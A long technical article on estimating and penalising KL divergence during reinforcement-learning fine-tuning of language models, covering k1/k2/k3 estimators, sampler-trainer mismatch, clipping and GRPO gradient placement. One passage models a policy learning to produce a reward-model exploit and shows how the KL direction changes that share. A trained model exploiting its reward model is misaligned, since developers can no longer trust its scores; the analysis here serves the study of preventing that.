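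Averaging can hide the gap between the sampler and the trainer even when the program compares the right two distributions. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token can trigger the collapse of a response. Such a token might have a probability above 0.4 under the sampler and 0.01 under the trainer, while the other tokens differ by about 0.001 on average. That token contributes 3.7 nats, but it adds only 0.0009 to the per-token average of a 4,000-token response, and averaging over a batch of a thousand responses would make it undetectable.

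Extreme tokens are more common in some architectures. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the gap as a shift in the log-odds of the sampled token. The shifts clustered tightly around zero in a dense model but had a heavy tail in a mixture-of-experts model, because a tiny numerical difference can send a token through different sub-networks. For these models, logging the largest gap per batch is more informative than logging only the mean.

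### Whether the gap is constant or grows

The gap can grow during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics and tracked the absolute difference between the two engines' log-probabilities for each response. The difference began to rise around step 300, as validation accuracy collapsed. Cutting the learning rate from 10^-6 to 10^-7 suppressed the rise. They hypothesize that training moves the weights into regions where small numerical differences have larger effects.

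Li and colleagues separate two parts of the gap. They run the trainer once more with the weights that the sampler used, and split the difference for each token:

log π − log μ = (log π − log π_old) + (log π_old − log μ).

The first bracket is the lag, which grows as the trainer updates its weights while the sampler keeps old ones. The second is the numerical difference between the engines, which stayed roughly constant in Li and colleagues' runs. That does not necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the runs lasted only 40 steps and were deliberately limited to models that had not collapsed.

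Li and colleagues trained several Qwen3-0.6B models on Countdown, an arithmetic game, without either fault, and used the average KL between two of them as the unit of normal deviation. With a sampler compressed to 8 bits and no correction, the trained model ended 12.7 units from normal training and solved 26.4% of test problems, compared with 46.5% for normal training. With a sampler that kept the initial weights throughout, it ended 345 units away and solved 0.2%. On Qwen3-1.7B, they also found collapses that did not show up in a KL averaged over the sampler's text. A stale sampler does not generate the text that the updated policy would, so failures in that text contribute nothing to the average.

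Some teams reduce the numerical part of the gap at its source. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, blame rounding in BF16, the usual 16-bit number format. The next number BF16 can represent after 1 is 1.0078, compared with 1.00098 in FP16, another 16-bit format. Switching both the training and inference engines to FP16 greatly reduced the gap. They measured it with top-p off and a temperature of 1, since the filter would otherwise have added to the gap. Greater precision on one side alone is not enough. *Defeating the trainer-generator* reports that, in experiments with a sampler separate from the trainer, GRPO failed to converge exactly when the two used different effective precisions.

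### Telling chance from a fault

A simple bound, again a calculation rather than a published test, shows whether chance can explain a negative reading. If the responses are independent samples from the policy, the sum of k1 over every token in the batch is −T or lower with probability at most e^−T. This follows from Markov's inequality, because the product of all the ratios r is nonnegative and averages at most 1, and a sum of −T or lower means that the product is at least e^T.

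If 512 responses average −0.02 nats each, their total is −10.2, and the probability of a total that low or lower by chance is less than 1 in 28,000. If 100 tokens average −0.005 nats each, the total is −0.5 and the bound is 61%, which is no evidence of a fault. The −5529.82 in the forum log could not be due to chance even if it came from one response. The bound is loose, so a reading that passes this test may still be wrong. Over thousands of batches, a few totals around −5 are to be expected.

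The cause is easiest to look for in the first batch of a run, before any update, when k1 should be zero for every token apart from rounding. Nonzero values suggest a difference in how the program scores the two models, such as a temperature applied to only one of them or log-probabilities from different engines. This test can't detect a top-k filter, because identical models assign identical log-probabilities to any text. The filter's effect appears in k3 − k1 only after the policy has changed. Hugging Face suggests returning to the recommended generation settings and checking whether the problem persists. Padding errors can be checked by scoring one response alone and again inside a padded batch, since the summed log-probabilities should agree to within rounding.

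## When k3 misses what the policy has stopped saying

Even when all tokens are sampled from the policy, k3 can greatly underestimate the KL divergence if the policy has nearly stopped producing text that the reference still produces. Reinforcement learning commonly narrows a policy's output in this way. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to concentrate on few outcomes to maximising expected reward. A KL penalty counteracts this pressure without removing it, and the paper warns that the penalty needs careful tuning.

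In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute Schulman's conclusion that k3 is strictly better. They accept that k3 can work well when the two distributions are close, but give examples of severe bias and infinite variance when the distributions are not close.

### The condition for an unbiased k3

k3 is unbiased only if r averages 1 under the policy. That average is the total probability that the reference gives to everything the policy can produce, so it falls below 1 when the reference can produce something that the policy cannot.

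In the first example from Liu and colleagues, the policy draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and the reference draws one uniformly between 0 and 2. The policy's density is twice the reference's between 0 and 1, so the true KL is log 2, or 0.693 nats. Every sample has r = 0.5, so k1 is always 0.693 and k3 is always log 2 − 0.5 = 0.193. Because k3 is the same for every sample, neither a larger batch nor an error bar would reveal the mistake. The difference k3 − k1 would reveal it, because it is always −0.5.

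In general, by the same reasoning, k3 underestimates the true KL on average by the total probability that the reference model assigns to outputs the policy cannot produce.

A language model's last step, the softmax function, gives every token a probability above zero, so k3 is formally unbiased. But in practice, a token can be so improbable that no batch contains it.

### A narrow policy

The second example has no outcomes of zero probability. The reference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the policy is one with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. The true KL is 1.134 nats. Liu and colleagues ran the estimators four times, with 10,000 samples per run.

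| Run | k1 average | k1 standard deviation | k3 average | k3 standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.127 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 8.8 |
| 2 | 1.134 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 1.135 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1.126 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 26.7 |

k1 was within 1% of the true value every time, while k3 was 14% to 42% too low. The run with the smallest scatter in k3 also had the worst average. An error bar computed from run 3 would be about ±0.015, but the estimate is 0.47 too low, some 32 times as much.

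Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling error rather than bias, and a rough calculation supports this. The furthest of 10,000 samples typically lies about four of the policy's standard deviations from its mean, so the samples in a run cover the range from about −0.7 to 0.9. Only 57% of the reference's probability lies in that range, so the average of r is about 0.57 instead of 1, and k3 is about 0.71.

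The missing 43% would have to come from very rare samples with very large r. Run 4 probably contained one. A single value of about 2,700 among 10,000 samples would produce the run's standard deviation of 26.7 and raise its average by 0.27. A typical run would need around 10^16 samples to cover 90% of the reference model's probability.

### Why the variance is infinite

The extra noise in k3 comes from r, whose variance under the policy is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (r − 1)². *RL-PLUS* (2025) includes a lemma with the same result for any importance ratio, and notes that the variance can be extremely large even when the policy can produce everything the reference can.

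For discrete outcomes, the chi-squared divergence is the sum of π_ref²/π, minus 1. As the policy stops producing an outcome that the reference still produces, that outcome's term in the sum grows without limit, while its term in the KL, π × log(π/π_ref), shrinks to zero. The outcomes that contribute least to the KL can therefore contribute most to the noise in k3.

For the two normal distributions, the sum becomes an integral over x. The squared reference density falls off as exp(−x²/σ_ref²), and dividing by the policy's density multiplies it by a factor that grows as exp(x²/2σ²). The integral is finite only if the policy's variance σ² is more than half the reference's. In the test, the policy's variance is 0.04, below the threshold of 0.5, so the variance of k3 is infinite. The average of k3 still approaches the true KL as samples accumulate, but its sample standard deviation does not converge,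 which is why it ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

Schulman's tests met the condition because both distributions had a variance of 1. In those tests, the chi-squared divergence was only 0.01 at a KL of 0.005 and 1.7 at a KL of 0.5.

### The same failure with two tokens

At a single position in a text, the variance of k3 is finite because the vocabulary is finite and every probability is above zero, but it can still be large enough to make the estimate useless. The following example is calculated from the definitions, not measured on a language model.

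The reference gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy gives them 0.999 and 0.001. The true KL is 0.685 nats. A batch of 100 samples from the policy misses the rare token about 90% of the time.

| Rare tokens among 100 samples | Probability | k1 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.5% | 0.692 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.623 | 5.12 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.554 | 10.04 |

When the rare token is not sampled, k1 is 1% too high and k3 is 72% too low, almost the same as in the uniform example. When it is sampled, r is 500 and that one sample adds 493 to the sum for k3. The chi-squared divergence is 249. To reduce the standard deviation of the averaged estimate to 10% of the true KL, k1 needs about 10 samples and k3 needs about 52,000.

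The k3 estimate can also move in the wrong direction during training. The next table tracks the policy as it drops the second token and includes the median estimate from batches of 100 samples.

| Policy's probability for the second token | True KL | Median k1 | Median k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.368 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 0.01 | 0.637 | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| 0.001 | 0.685 | 0.692 | 0.193 |
| 0.0001 | 0.692 | 0.693 | 0.193 |

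Judged by k3 alone, the policy would appear to drift away from the reference and then come most of the way back, when it has actually stopped producing the token.

Real batches are much larger, which delays the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose a batch has 256 responses of 1,000 tokens each, one position in a hundred is a choice like this one, the models agree everywhere else, and the policy gives the dropped token a probability of one in a million. The dropped token will almost certainly appear at none of the 2,560 such positions. k3's estimate is then 0.0019 nats per token, while the true value is 0.0069.

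### Where k3 is still the better choice

The variance formula from Amini and colleagues implies that, for a single draw, k3 is less noisy than k1 exactly when the chi-squared divergence is less than twice the sum of KL(π‖π_ref) and KL(π_ref‖π). For two close distributions, the chi-squared divergence is about equal to that sum, so k3 is clearly less noisy. In the two-token example, k3 remains less noisy as long as the policy gives the second token a probability of about 0.1 or more. At 0.001, the chi-squared divergence is 249 and twice the sum is 6.9, so k3 is much noisier.

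Typical drift is a few thousandths of a nat per token, so this rule favours k3 at most positions in a language model's text. When k3 fails there, the failures show up as occasional spikes. In a batch of 100,000 tokens with a true drift of 0.005 nats per token, one sampled token with r = 500 adds 0.0049 to the k3 estimate, nearly doubling it. The same token changes k1 by less than 0.0001.

Large values like these may also help explain why training collapsed in *A Comedy of Estimators* when k3 was in the reward. The paper links the collapse to high bias and variance.

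### Clipping

Some libraries cap the estimate, which removes the spikes. In verl, ByteDance's open-source reinforcement learning library, the function that computes the KL penalty clips log r to the range −20 to 20 for k3, then caps k3 itself at 10 per token. Neither limit applies to k1 or k2. The reason given in a code comment is numerical stability. An older release of verl has the same limits.

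The second limit takes effect when a token is about 14 times as probable under the reference as under the policy. That ratio is modest, and it occurs where the policy is dropping something. In the two-token example, the limit reduces the rare token's contribution to the sum from 493 to 10. The standard deviation of a single sample falls from 15.6 to 0.31, but the long-run average of k3 also falls, from 0.685 to 0.202. The unclipped estimate is right on average, though rarely in any one batch, whereas the clipped estimate is consistently 70% too low. With the same limit, k3 in the narrow-policy test would settle at about 0.62 instead of 1.134.

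When the program uses plain k3 as a loss, a token above the limit also has a gradient of zero, so the penalty has no effect on that token just when the policy has nearly stopped producing it.

More than one library clips. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) applies a softer cap to large ratios in its k3-style estimators, to prevent numerical overflow, and computes no KL loss for responses that reach the length limit. Clipping makes a KL curve look smoother, so users have to check the code for such limits before trusting the curve. The simplest safeguard is to log an unclipped k1 next to k3.

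### Dropped behaviours cost little KL

Even the exact KL divergence rises little when the policy stops producing some of the reference model's responses. If the policy drops a share m of the reference's responses and keeps the rest in the same proportions, the divergence is only −log(1 − m) nats. When the dropped responses never appear in the batch, k3 underestimates this by m.

| Share of the reference's responses dropped | True KL per response | k3 reading |
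|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.00005 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 90% | 2.303 | 1.403 |

When the policy stops producing responses that held a small share m of the reference model's probability, the KL is about m but k3 gives about m²/2, which is 200 times too low at m = 1%. Every remaining response has a slightly higher probability under the policy, so r − 1 is −m for all of them. k3 adds r − 1 to −log r to reduce noise, but here that cancels nearly all of the KL.

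The true KL is also small in such cases. Suppose a reference model solves half its mathematics problems with algebra and half by writing a program, and the policy stops writing programs. The KL rises by 0.69 nats per response, all of it at the point where the two kinds of answer diverge. Over a 1,000-token response, that is 0.0007 nats per token, less than the typical gap between a sampling engine and its trainer. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.035 units of reward.

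A KL penalty often cannot stop the policy from losing a kind of response. Tang and Munos show that the policy maximising reward minus β times the KL gives each response its probability under the reference, multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If a reward model scores every algebraic answer 0.5 higher than every program, then at β = 0.05 the best policy multiplies the reference's odds of algebra over programs by e^10, or about 22,000. Its KL is barely higher than it would be if programs were only rare.

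If the policy stops a behaviour that the reference shows in 1% of responses, such as asking a clarifying question, this adds only 0.01 nats per response to the KL, which no ordinary training log would show. If the total drift is 8 nats per response and the log-ratios are roughly normal, k1 has a standard deviation of about 4 nats, and reducing its standard error to 0.01 would take 160,000 responses. A new behaviour that the reference shows once in a million responses and the policy shows in 1% of them adds more, about 0.08 nats.

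In the two-token example, KL(π_ref‖π) is 2.76 nats, four times KL(π‖π_ref). Estimating it requires text sampled from the reference, because on the policy's own samples, Schulman's estimator for this direction gives 0.153 in the 90% of batches that miss the rare token.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea. After training on mathematics with a KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, or with no penalty, the paper's models could solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before. The proposed method collects responses from the starting model before training, on problems that it nearly always solves, and penalises the policy for making those responses less probable. It applies no penalty on harder problems. The method did better than GRPO both with a single attempt per problem and with several. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the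 KL's direction, because the method also keeps training the policy on correct answers and leaves it unpenalised on hard problems.

The same approach works for monitoring. A team can generate a set of responses from the reference once, before training, and score them under the policy at intervals. The resulting estimate of KL(π_ref‖π) still weights each behaviour by how often the reference shows it. If the policy makes a behaviour found in 1% of reference responses a thousand times rarer, the KL rises by only 0.06 nats. A team that cares about a rare behaviour would do better to choose prompts on which the reference shows it often.

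## Summing over the vocabulary instead of using the sampled token

At each position, k1, k2 and k3 use only the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to the token sampled from the policy. Amini and colleagues instead use the probabilities of the whole vocabulary to compute the exact KL between the next-token distributions of the policy and the reference model. Their estimator does this at each position of a sampled response and sums the values.

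In the first three-token example, k1 gave 0.953 for the response AABA and −0.444 for BAB. The exact KL at each position is 0.259 nats, so the new estimator gives 1.037 for every four-token response and 0.778 for every three-token one. In real text the probabilities depend on the earlier words, so the estimate still varies between responses, but less than k1 does.

### The Rao–Blackwell argument

Rao–Blackwellization is a standard statistical method that reduces noise by replacing a random quantity with its average over part of the randomness, when that average can be computed. Here it fixes the text before a position and averages k1 over every possible next token, weighted by the policy's probabilities. This gives the sum of π × (log π − log π_ref) over the vocabulary, which is the KL at that position.

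The estimator is unbiased because averaging over the next token and then over the text before it gives the same result as averaging over both at once. By the chain rule, the averages at all positions add up to the KL divergence between the two models' response distributions. The estimator is never negative because every term in the sum is a KL divergence.

At a single position, the variance of k1 has two parts. The exact KL varies with the preceding text, and the sampled token's log-ratio varies around that KL. The exact sum removes only the second part, so its variance at that position cannot exceed that of k1.

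Amini and colleagues claim the same guarantee for whole responses, but Re and colleagues disproved this with a counterexample. The policy starts with A or B with equal probability, then has only one possible continuation. The reference starts with A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4. After A, it always continues as the policy does, but after B, it does so only a third of the time.

| Response begins with | k1, first token | k1, second token | k1, total | Exact KLs, total |
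|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.693 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.144 |
| B | −0.405 | +1.099 | 0.693 | 1.242 |

Both estimators average 0.693 nats, the true KL, but k1 gives that value every time, while the exact sum has a standard deviation of 0.549. In k1, the low log-ratio of B at the first token offsets the large disagreement that follows. The exact sum replaces that log-ratio with its average, which removes the offset. Amini and colleagues overlook this in their proof because they treat log-ratios from separately sampled responses as if they came from a single response.

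The total is noisier than k1 only when tokens with low log-ratios lead, strongly enough, into text where the models disagree more.

### The GPT-2 experiments

In the film-review experiment, the exact sum was less noisy than k1. The policy was a GPT-2 model trained to prefer whichever of two reviews a sentiment classifier rated as more positive. The table gives the standard deviation, in nats, of the KL estimate over all 512 prompts, for a KL of 6.76.

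| Responses per prompt | k1 | Exact KL per position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With one response per prompt, the exact sum has about half the variance of k1, so k1 needs about twice as many responses for the same accuracy. Both estimators averaged 6.76.

When Re and colleagues repeated the experiment, the standard deviation fell from 3.32 for k1 to 2.05 for the exact sum. At a KL of 6.69, that reduces the number of responses needed for a standard error of 10% from about 25 to about 9. They lowered the standard deviation further, to 1.90, by subtracting a fitted multiple of the next-token noise from k1. A multiple of 0 gives k1 and 1 gives the exact sum. In their counterexample, the best multiple is 0.

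Amini and colleagues tested k3 only on whole responses, so their experiment doesn't show how much the exact sum improves on per-token k3. The improvement should be small at positions where the two models nearly agree, because k3 already removes most of the noise there.

The exact method was also used in training, with a matching formula for the gradient of the KL. The algorithm was RLOO, a relative of GRPO, and the reward was the classifier's score for positive sentiment. The reward and the KL varied widely across five runs with k1, while all five runs with the exact method reached high rewards at a reasonable KL.

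Amini and colleagues then trained 18 models with each method, using values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and identified the models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The exact method produced 76% of these models, and 95% of those with a KL below 5 nats. Both shares were statistically significant. These results come from a small model writing film reviews and may not hold for long reasoning responses.

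The exact KL cannot simply replace k1 in a penalty on the reward. PPO libraries compute k1 once, with the old policy's probabilities, and reweight it as the policy changes. Amini and colleagues show that putting the exact KL into that formula changes its expected value, and warn against it. Unlike k1, the exact KL at a position is the same whichever token the policy drew there, so it gives no information about which token to make less probable.

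### Dropped tokens and unreached text

The exact sum is most useful where the policy has nearly stopped producing a token. In the earlier two-token case, a single visit to the position gives

0.999 × log(0.999/0.5) + 0.001 × log(0.001/0.5) = 0.691 − 0.006 = 0.685,

which is the true value, whichever token the policy draws. The k3 estimate was usually 0.193. The same visit also gives the opposite-direction KL at that position, 2.76 nats.

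Summing over the vocabulary also corrects part of the error from filtered sampling. In the earlier example where the sampler kept only the top two tokens, k1 averaged −0.172, but the exact KL at that position is 0.140 regardless of how the program draws the token. But the text before each position still comes from the wrong distribution, which can matter more.

In the earlier minimum-length example, where k1 summed to −44 nats over 20 forced tokens, the exact KL is 1.76 nats at each position and sums to 35. The true KL over those positions is about 2, because the policy would rarely continue past the first. The exact sum cannot be negative, so it doesn't reveal this error.

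The estimate omits any KL in text that no sampled response reaches. Suppose that, in the two-token case, training has also damaged what the policy writes after the rare token, and the KL over that text is 50 nats. The true KL is then 0.685 + 0.001 × 50 = 0.735. In about 90% of batches of 100 responses, no response contains the rare token, and the estimate is 0.685. If one response does contain it, the estimate is 1.185.

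The average over many batches is correct, but a typical batch doesn't show the damage. A team can check for it by starting the response with the rare token and letting the policy continue.

### Memory and data transfer

Summing over the vocabulary takes little extra computing time. Amini and colleagues point out that a model already computes a probability for every vocabulary token at each position, and the KL adds only a few operations per token.

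Storage is the larger burden. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) reports typical vocabularies of 130,000 to 260,000 tokens, and the exact KL needs one number per vocabulary token at each position from both the policy and the reference. For 256 responses of 1,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 130,000 and two bytes per number, that is 67 GB per model. The sampled estimators need about 1 MB for both models together. If the reference runs on separate machines, sending its 67 GB over the network takes about five seconds per batch at 100 gigabits per second.

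A program that only monitors drift can avoid most of this. If both models run on the same machine, it can process a few thousand positions at a time, keep one KL value for each, and discard the distributions. It can also compute the exact KL on just 16 responses, which needs about 4 GB per model, and compare the result with the k3 estimate on the same text. A program that uses the KL as a loss can save less memory, because it needs the policy's distributions again to compute the gradient.

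### Top-k KL

Most of the probability at a position usually belongs to a few tokens, and Zhang and Ba use this to reduce storage. Their estimator sums π × (log π − log π_ref) exactly over the policy's k most probable tokens. It then draws one extra token from the rest of the vocabulary (the tail) and adds that token's log-ratio, multiplied by the tail's total probability. For any k, the estimate averaged over the extra draw equals the exact KL at that position. With k = 0 the estimator is k1 computed on the extra token, and with k equal to the vocabulary size it is the exact KL.

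Zhang and Ba prove that the variance at each position is no higher than that of k1. With k = 32, the program stores about 4,000 times fewer probabilities than it would for the full sum.

The extra token adds little computation, so simplicity is the only reason some versions leave it out. Leaving it out can make the estimate badly wrong, as in the other three-token example, where π = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), π_ref = (0.6, 0.35, 0.05) and k = 2.

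| Estimate | Nats |
|---|---|
| Exact KL | 0.140 |
| Top two tokens only | −0.137 |
| Top two tokens, both models rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.0001 |
| Top two tokens plus one tail token | 0.140 |

The sum over the top two tokens is negative because all of the policy's gain in probability is in the tail. Rescaling prevents negative values, but the rescaled sum doesn't measure probability moving between the top tokens and the tail. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) uses the rescaled form with k = 16 as its default loss for on-policy distillation, which trains a student model on its own responses to match a teacher.

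A tail of 20% is unusually large, but small tails also matter when the drift is small. Suppose the top 32 tokens hold 99% of the probability under the reference and 99.5% under the policy, with relative probabilities unchanged within the top 32 and within the tail. The true KL is 0.0015 nats, but the sum over the top 32 alone is 0.0050. If the policy's share is 98.5% instead, the true KL is 0.0011 and the sum is −0.0050. A program that logs top-k KL as a measure of drift should therefore keep the tail token.

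### Top-k KL in training

Zhang and Ba trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and measured its average score on seven datasets. Most of their runs also replaced the fixed reference model with one that slowly follows the policy.

| Reference | KL estimate used as a loss | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | k3 | 31.2% |
| Moving | k3 | 34.8% |
| Moving | Top-k, KL(π‖π_ref) | 36.4% |
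| Moving | Top-k, KL(π‖π_ref), plus a push towards the tail | 42.5% |
| Moving | Top-k, KL(π_ref‖π) | 42.3% |

The paper's 35.6% improvement is the relative gain from 31.2% to 42.3%, which reflects both the moving reference and top-k KL. Comparing 34.8% with 42.3% comes closer to isolating the effect of the estimator, because k3 as a loss also minimises KL(π_ref‖π). However, the 42.3% run used half the learning rate, so the 7.5-point difference can't all be credited to top-k KL.

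For KL(π‖π_ref), top-k alone reached only 36.4%. Most of the gain came from an added term that moves probability from the top tokens to the tail, which keeps the policy's choices more varied.

Leaving out the tail token made almost no difference to training at k = 32, where the average was 42.2% instead of 42.3%. Zhang and Ba also compared gradients on random distributions over 32,000 tokens. Top-k with the tail token had a smaller error than the sampled estimator in every setting. Top-k without the tail token was more accurate when there were few samples, but its error stopped shrinking as samples were added. Zhang and Ba suggest keeping the tail token when k is small and considering dropping it when k is large.

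Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient KL Divergence Estimation via Truncated Top-K Integration for Large Language Models*, propose TIKE, a similar estimator for GRPO that reweights the result to correct for text that an older policy generated. They report that it closely tracks the exact sum with near-zero variance and consistently outperforms the sampled estimators in training.

### Support in training libraries

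In 2025, Amini and colleagues found that none of four open-source RLHF libraries (TRL, trlX, OpenRLHF and verl) implemented their method. They released their own code, as did Zhang and Ba. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists the sum over the vocabulary as a fourth estimator, "full", beside k1, k2 and k3. It describes this estimator as exact, which is true at a single position but not for a whole response.

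## The KL estimate used as a loss in GRPO

Penalising drift requires the gradient of the KL, the direction in which a small change to the policy's weights raises the KL fastest. An estimator can give the right KL value on average but the wrong gradient, so one that is accurate enough for monitoring drift may be unsuitable as a penalty.

RLHF with PPO applies the KL penalty through the reward. It computes k1 for each response, multiplies it by β and subtracts the result from the reward model's score. It then treats the penalised score as a constant that determines how strongly the optimiser raises or lowers the probability of that response.

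The 2024 DeepSeekMath paper, which introduced GRPO, moved the KL penalty into the loss. GRPO takes the rewards of all responses to a prompt, without the KL, then subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It adds β times each token's k3 to the loss, and automatic differentiation computes the gradient of k3 with respect to the weights.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let f(y) stand for k1, k2 or k3 computed on an outcome y. Its average is Σ π(y) × f(y), and the weights affect both factors, because f also contains π. The product rule and the identity ∇π = π × ∇log π give

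∇(average of f) = average of (f × ∇log π) + average of ∇f,

where ∇log π is the direction of weight change that makes the outcome more probable. The first term comes from the sampling, since new weights change which text the policy writes. The second comes from the formula, since new weights change the estimate for text already written.

Both *A Comedy of Estimators* and Tang and Munos explain that each placement gives only one of these terms. Putting the estimate in the loss gives the formula term, because automatic differentiation cannot go through token sampling, while putting it in the reward gives the sampling term, because the program treats the estimate as a constant.

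For k1, the formula term is the average of ∇log π, which equals Σ ∇π. Probabilities always sum to one, so this is zero. The sampling term is then the whole gradient of KL(π‖π_ref):

average of log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π.

So k1 in the reward is correct, while k1 in the loss adds noise and no penalty.

Differentiating k2 gives log(π/π_ref) × ∇log π for each sample, which is again the correct gradient, so k2 is correct as a loss even though its value is a biased estimate of the KL.

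Differentiating k3 gives (1 − r) × ∇log π. The ∇log π term averages to zero, as it did for k1, which leaves −r × ∇log π. Weighting the policy's samples by r = π_ref/π amounts to sampling from the reference, so the average is the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π). Using k3 as a loss therefore reduces KL(π_ref‖π), even though its value estimates KL(π‖π_ref).

Tang and Munos point out that this pull comes entirely from r − 1, the term Schulman added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by λ would scale the penalty by λ. With λ = 0.58, the least noisy choice in the Gaussian test at 0.5 nats, the average estimate would stay the same but the penalty would be 42% weaker.

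When k3 is part of the reward, its formula is not differentiated. The penalty's gradient is then the gradient of KL(π‖π_ref) minus the gradient of KL(π_ref‖π), so training pushes KL(π‖π_ref) down and KL(π_ref‖π) up.

The table illustrates the difference using the first three-token example, with π = (0.80, 0.19, 0.01) and π_ref = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20). It shows the average change in each token's score, the number that the softmax turns into a probability, after one gradient step of size 1 on the penalty alone.

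| Estimate and placement | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward, or k2 in the loss | −0.169 | +0.136 | +0.033 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k3 in the loss | −0.300 | +0.110 | +0.190 |
| k3 in the reward | +0.131 | +0.026 | −0.157 |

The policy overuses A and has nearly dropped C. The step corrects both when k3 is in the loss, with most of the increase going to C, and makes both worse when k3 is in the reward. The two k3 rows add up to the correct row because each supplies one term of the gradient.

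### The pull on one token

For a sampled token, every version of the penalty multiplies ∇log π by a coefficient. A positive coefficient lowers the token's probability and a negative one raises it. The correct coefficient is log(π/π_ref), and k3 in the loss has 1 − π_ref/π. Liu and colleagues, who disputed Schulman's verdict on k3, plotted the two for a token with a reference probability of 0.25. Their formulas give these values:

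| Policy's probability | Correct coefficient | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.28 | +0.72 |
| 0.5 | +0.69 | +0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.22 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | −3.2 | −24 |

The two coefficients are nearly equal when r is close to 1, because 1 − r is the first-order approximation of −log r. The gap grows as r moves away from 1 in either direction. The k3 coefficient can never exceed 1, however rarely the reference would produce the token. If the reference probability were one in a million and the policy's were 0.5, the correct coefficient would be 13.1 and k3's would be about 1.

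As the policy's probability for a token approaches zero, the k3 coefficient grows without limit in magnitude, but the policy samples the token less often. At a probability of 0.0001, the policy samples the token about once in 10,000 draws, with a coefficient of −2,499, for an average of −0.25 per draw. The correct coefficient is −7.8, for an average of −0.0008. Using k3 in the loss therefore raises the probability of nearly dropped tokens far more strongly on average than a correct penalty would, but through rare and very large updates. The variance of the k3 coefficient is the chi-squared divergence, which also makes k3 noisy as a measurement.

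Liu and colleagues suggest a bounded alternative for runs where stability matters most, with the difference π − π_ref as the coefficient. They trace this coefficient to the MiniMax-01 model and derive it from a squared-error penalty. It would be +0.65 in the table's first row and −0.24 in the last.

### Two penalties, two final policies

The direction of the KL also determines which policy training converges to. With a KL(π‖π_ref) penalty, the best policy follows the exp(reward/β) formula given earlier. With a KL(π_ref‖π) penalty, Tang and Munos give the best policy as β × π_ref/(c − reward), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. In their test with 100 options, training with k3 in the loss converged to this second policy instead of the intended one.

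The next table applies both formulas with β = 0.1, treating a whole response as a single choice. The first case is the earlier choice between algebra and programs, with programs scored 0.5 lower. In the second case, the reference model produces an exploit of the reward model once in a million responses, and the exploit scores 1 point above any other response.

| Share of the best policy's responses | KL(π‖π_ref) penalty | KL(π_ref‖π) penalty |
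|---|---|---|
| Programs, 50% under the reference | 0.7% | 9% |
| Exploit, 0.0001% under the reference | 2.2% | 90% |

With the KL penalty in the opposite direction, the policy keeps more of the reference model's behavior but is much freer to produce text that the reference would almost never write. This might suit a developer worried about lost variety, but not one worried about reward exploitation. These are the results of ideal training, which a per-token penalty on long text only approximates.

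### The effect on later tokens

GRPO computes its penalty at each token separately, so it also leaves out a token's effect on the text that follows. Tang and Munos give the full gradient for a response, in which each token's coefficient is the sum of the log-ratios from that token to the end. A per-token loss keeps only the token's own log-ratio, even with k2. With k3, it gives the gradient of the opposite-direction KL at each position, averaged over text from the policy, which is not the gradient of any divergence between whole responses.

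In the earlier example, the two models differ only in what follows the opening word "No". That word's log-ratio is zero, so a per-token loss has no effect on it and only pulls the text after "No" back towards the reference. The full gradient also makes "No" less frequent. If the later text could not change, reducing the frequency of "No" from 10% to 3.9% would minimize the KL, lowering it from 0.1 to 0.065 nats. The full gradient is correct for the KL, but it lowers the KL partly by avoiding a subject on which the models disagree, and a developer may not want that.

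### Low drift and high drift

Tang and Munos tested the placements on Llama models, using the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems, and four responses per gradient estimate. In the first experiment, they trained an 8B model with its starting weights as the reference and rewarded it for matching the right answer. They plotted reward against KL to the reference to compare runs with different β. With k1 in the loss, the model moved furthest from the reference for a given reward, as expected, since this penalty does nothing on average. The curves for k3 in the loss and for the correct per-token gradient nearly coincided.

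They suggest that drift was too small for the direction of the KL to matter, which fits the coefficients above. When every ratio is within 20% of 1, the KL values in the two directions differ by little more than a tenth.

The second experiment used no reward and trained the 8B model by on-policy distillation to lower its KL to a 70B model, so the two distributions started far apart. The correct per-token gradient steadily reduced the KL, while k3 in the loss made little progress. Gradients for whole responses reduced the KL faster than any per-token loss. Subtracting the average KL of the other responses lowered the noise and sped this up further, as did dropping the log-ratios of earlier tokens, which add only noise to a token's coefficient.

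The distillation result confirms that k3 in the loss does not minimise KL(π‖π_ref). It doesn't show that the resulting 8B model was worse at anything else, because the measure of success was that same KL.

### Reward against loss

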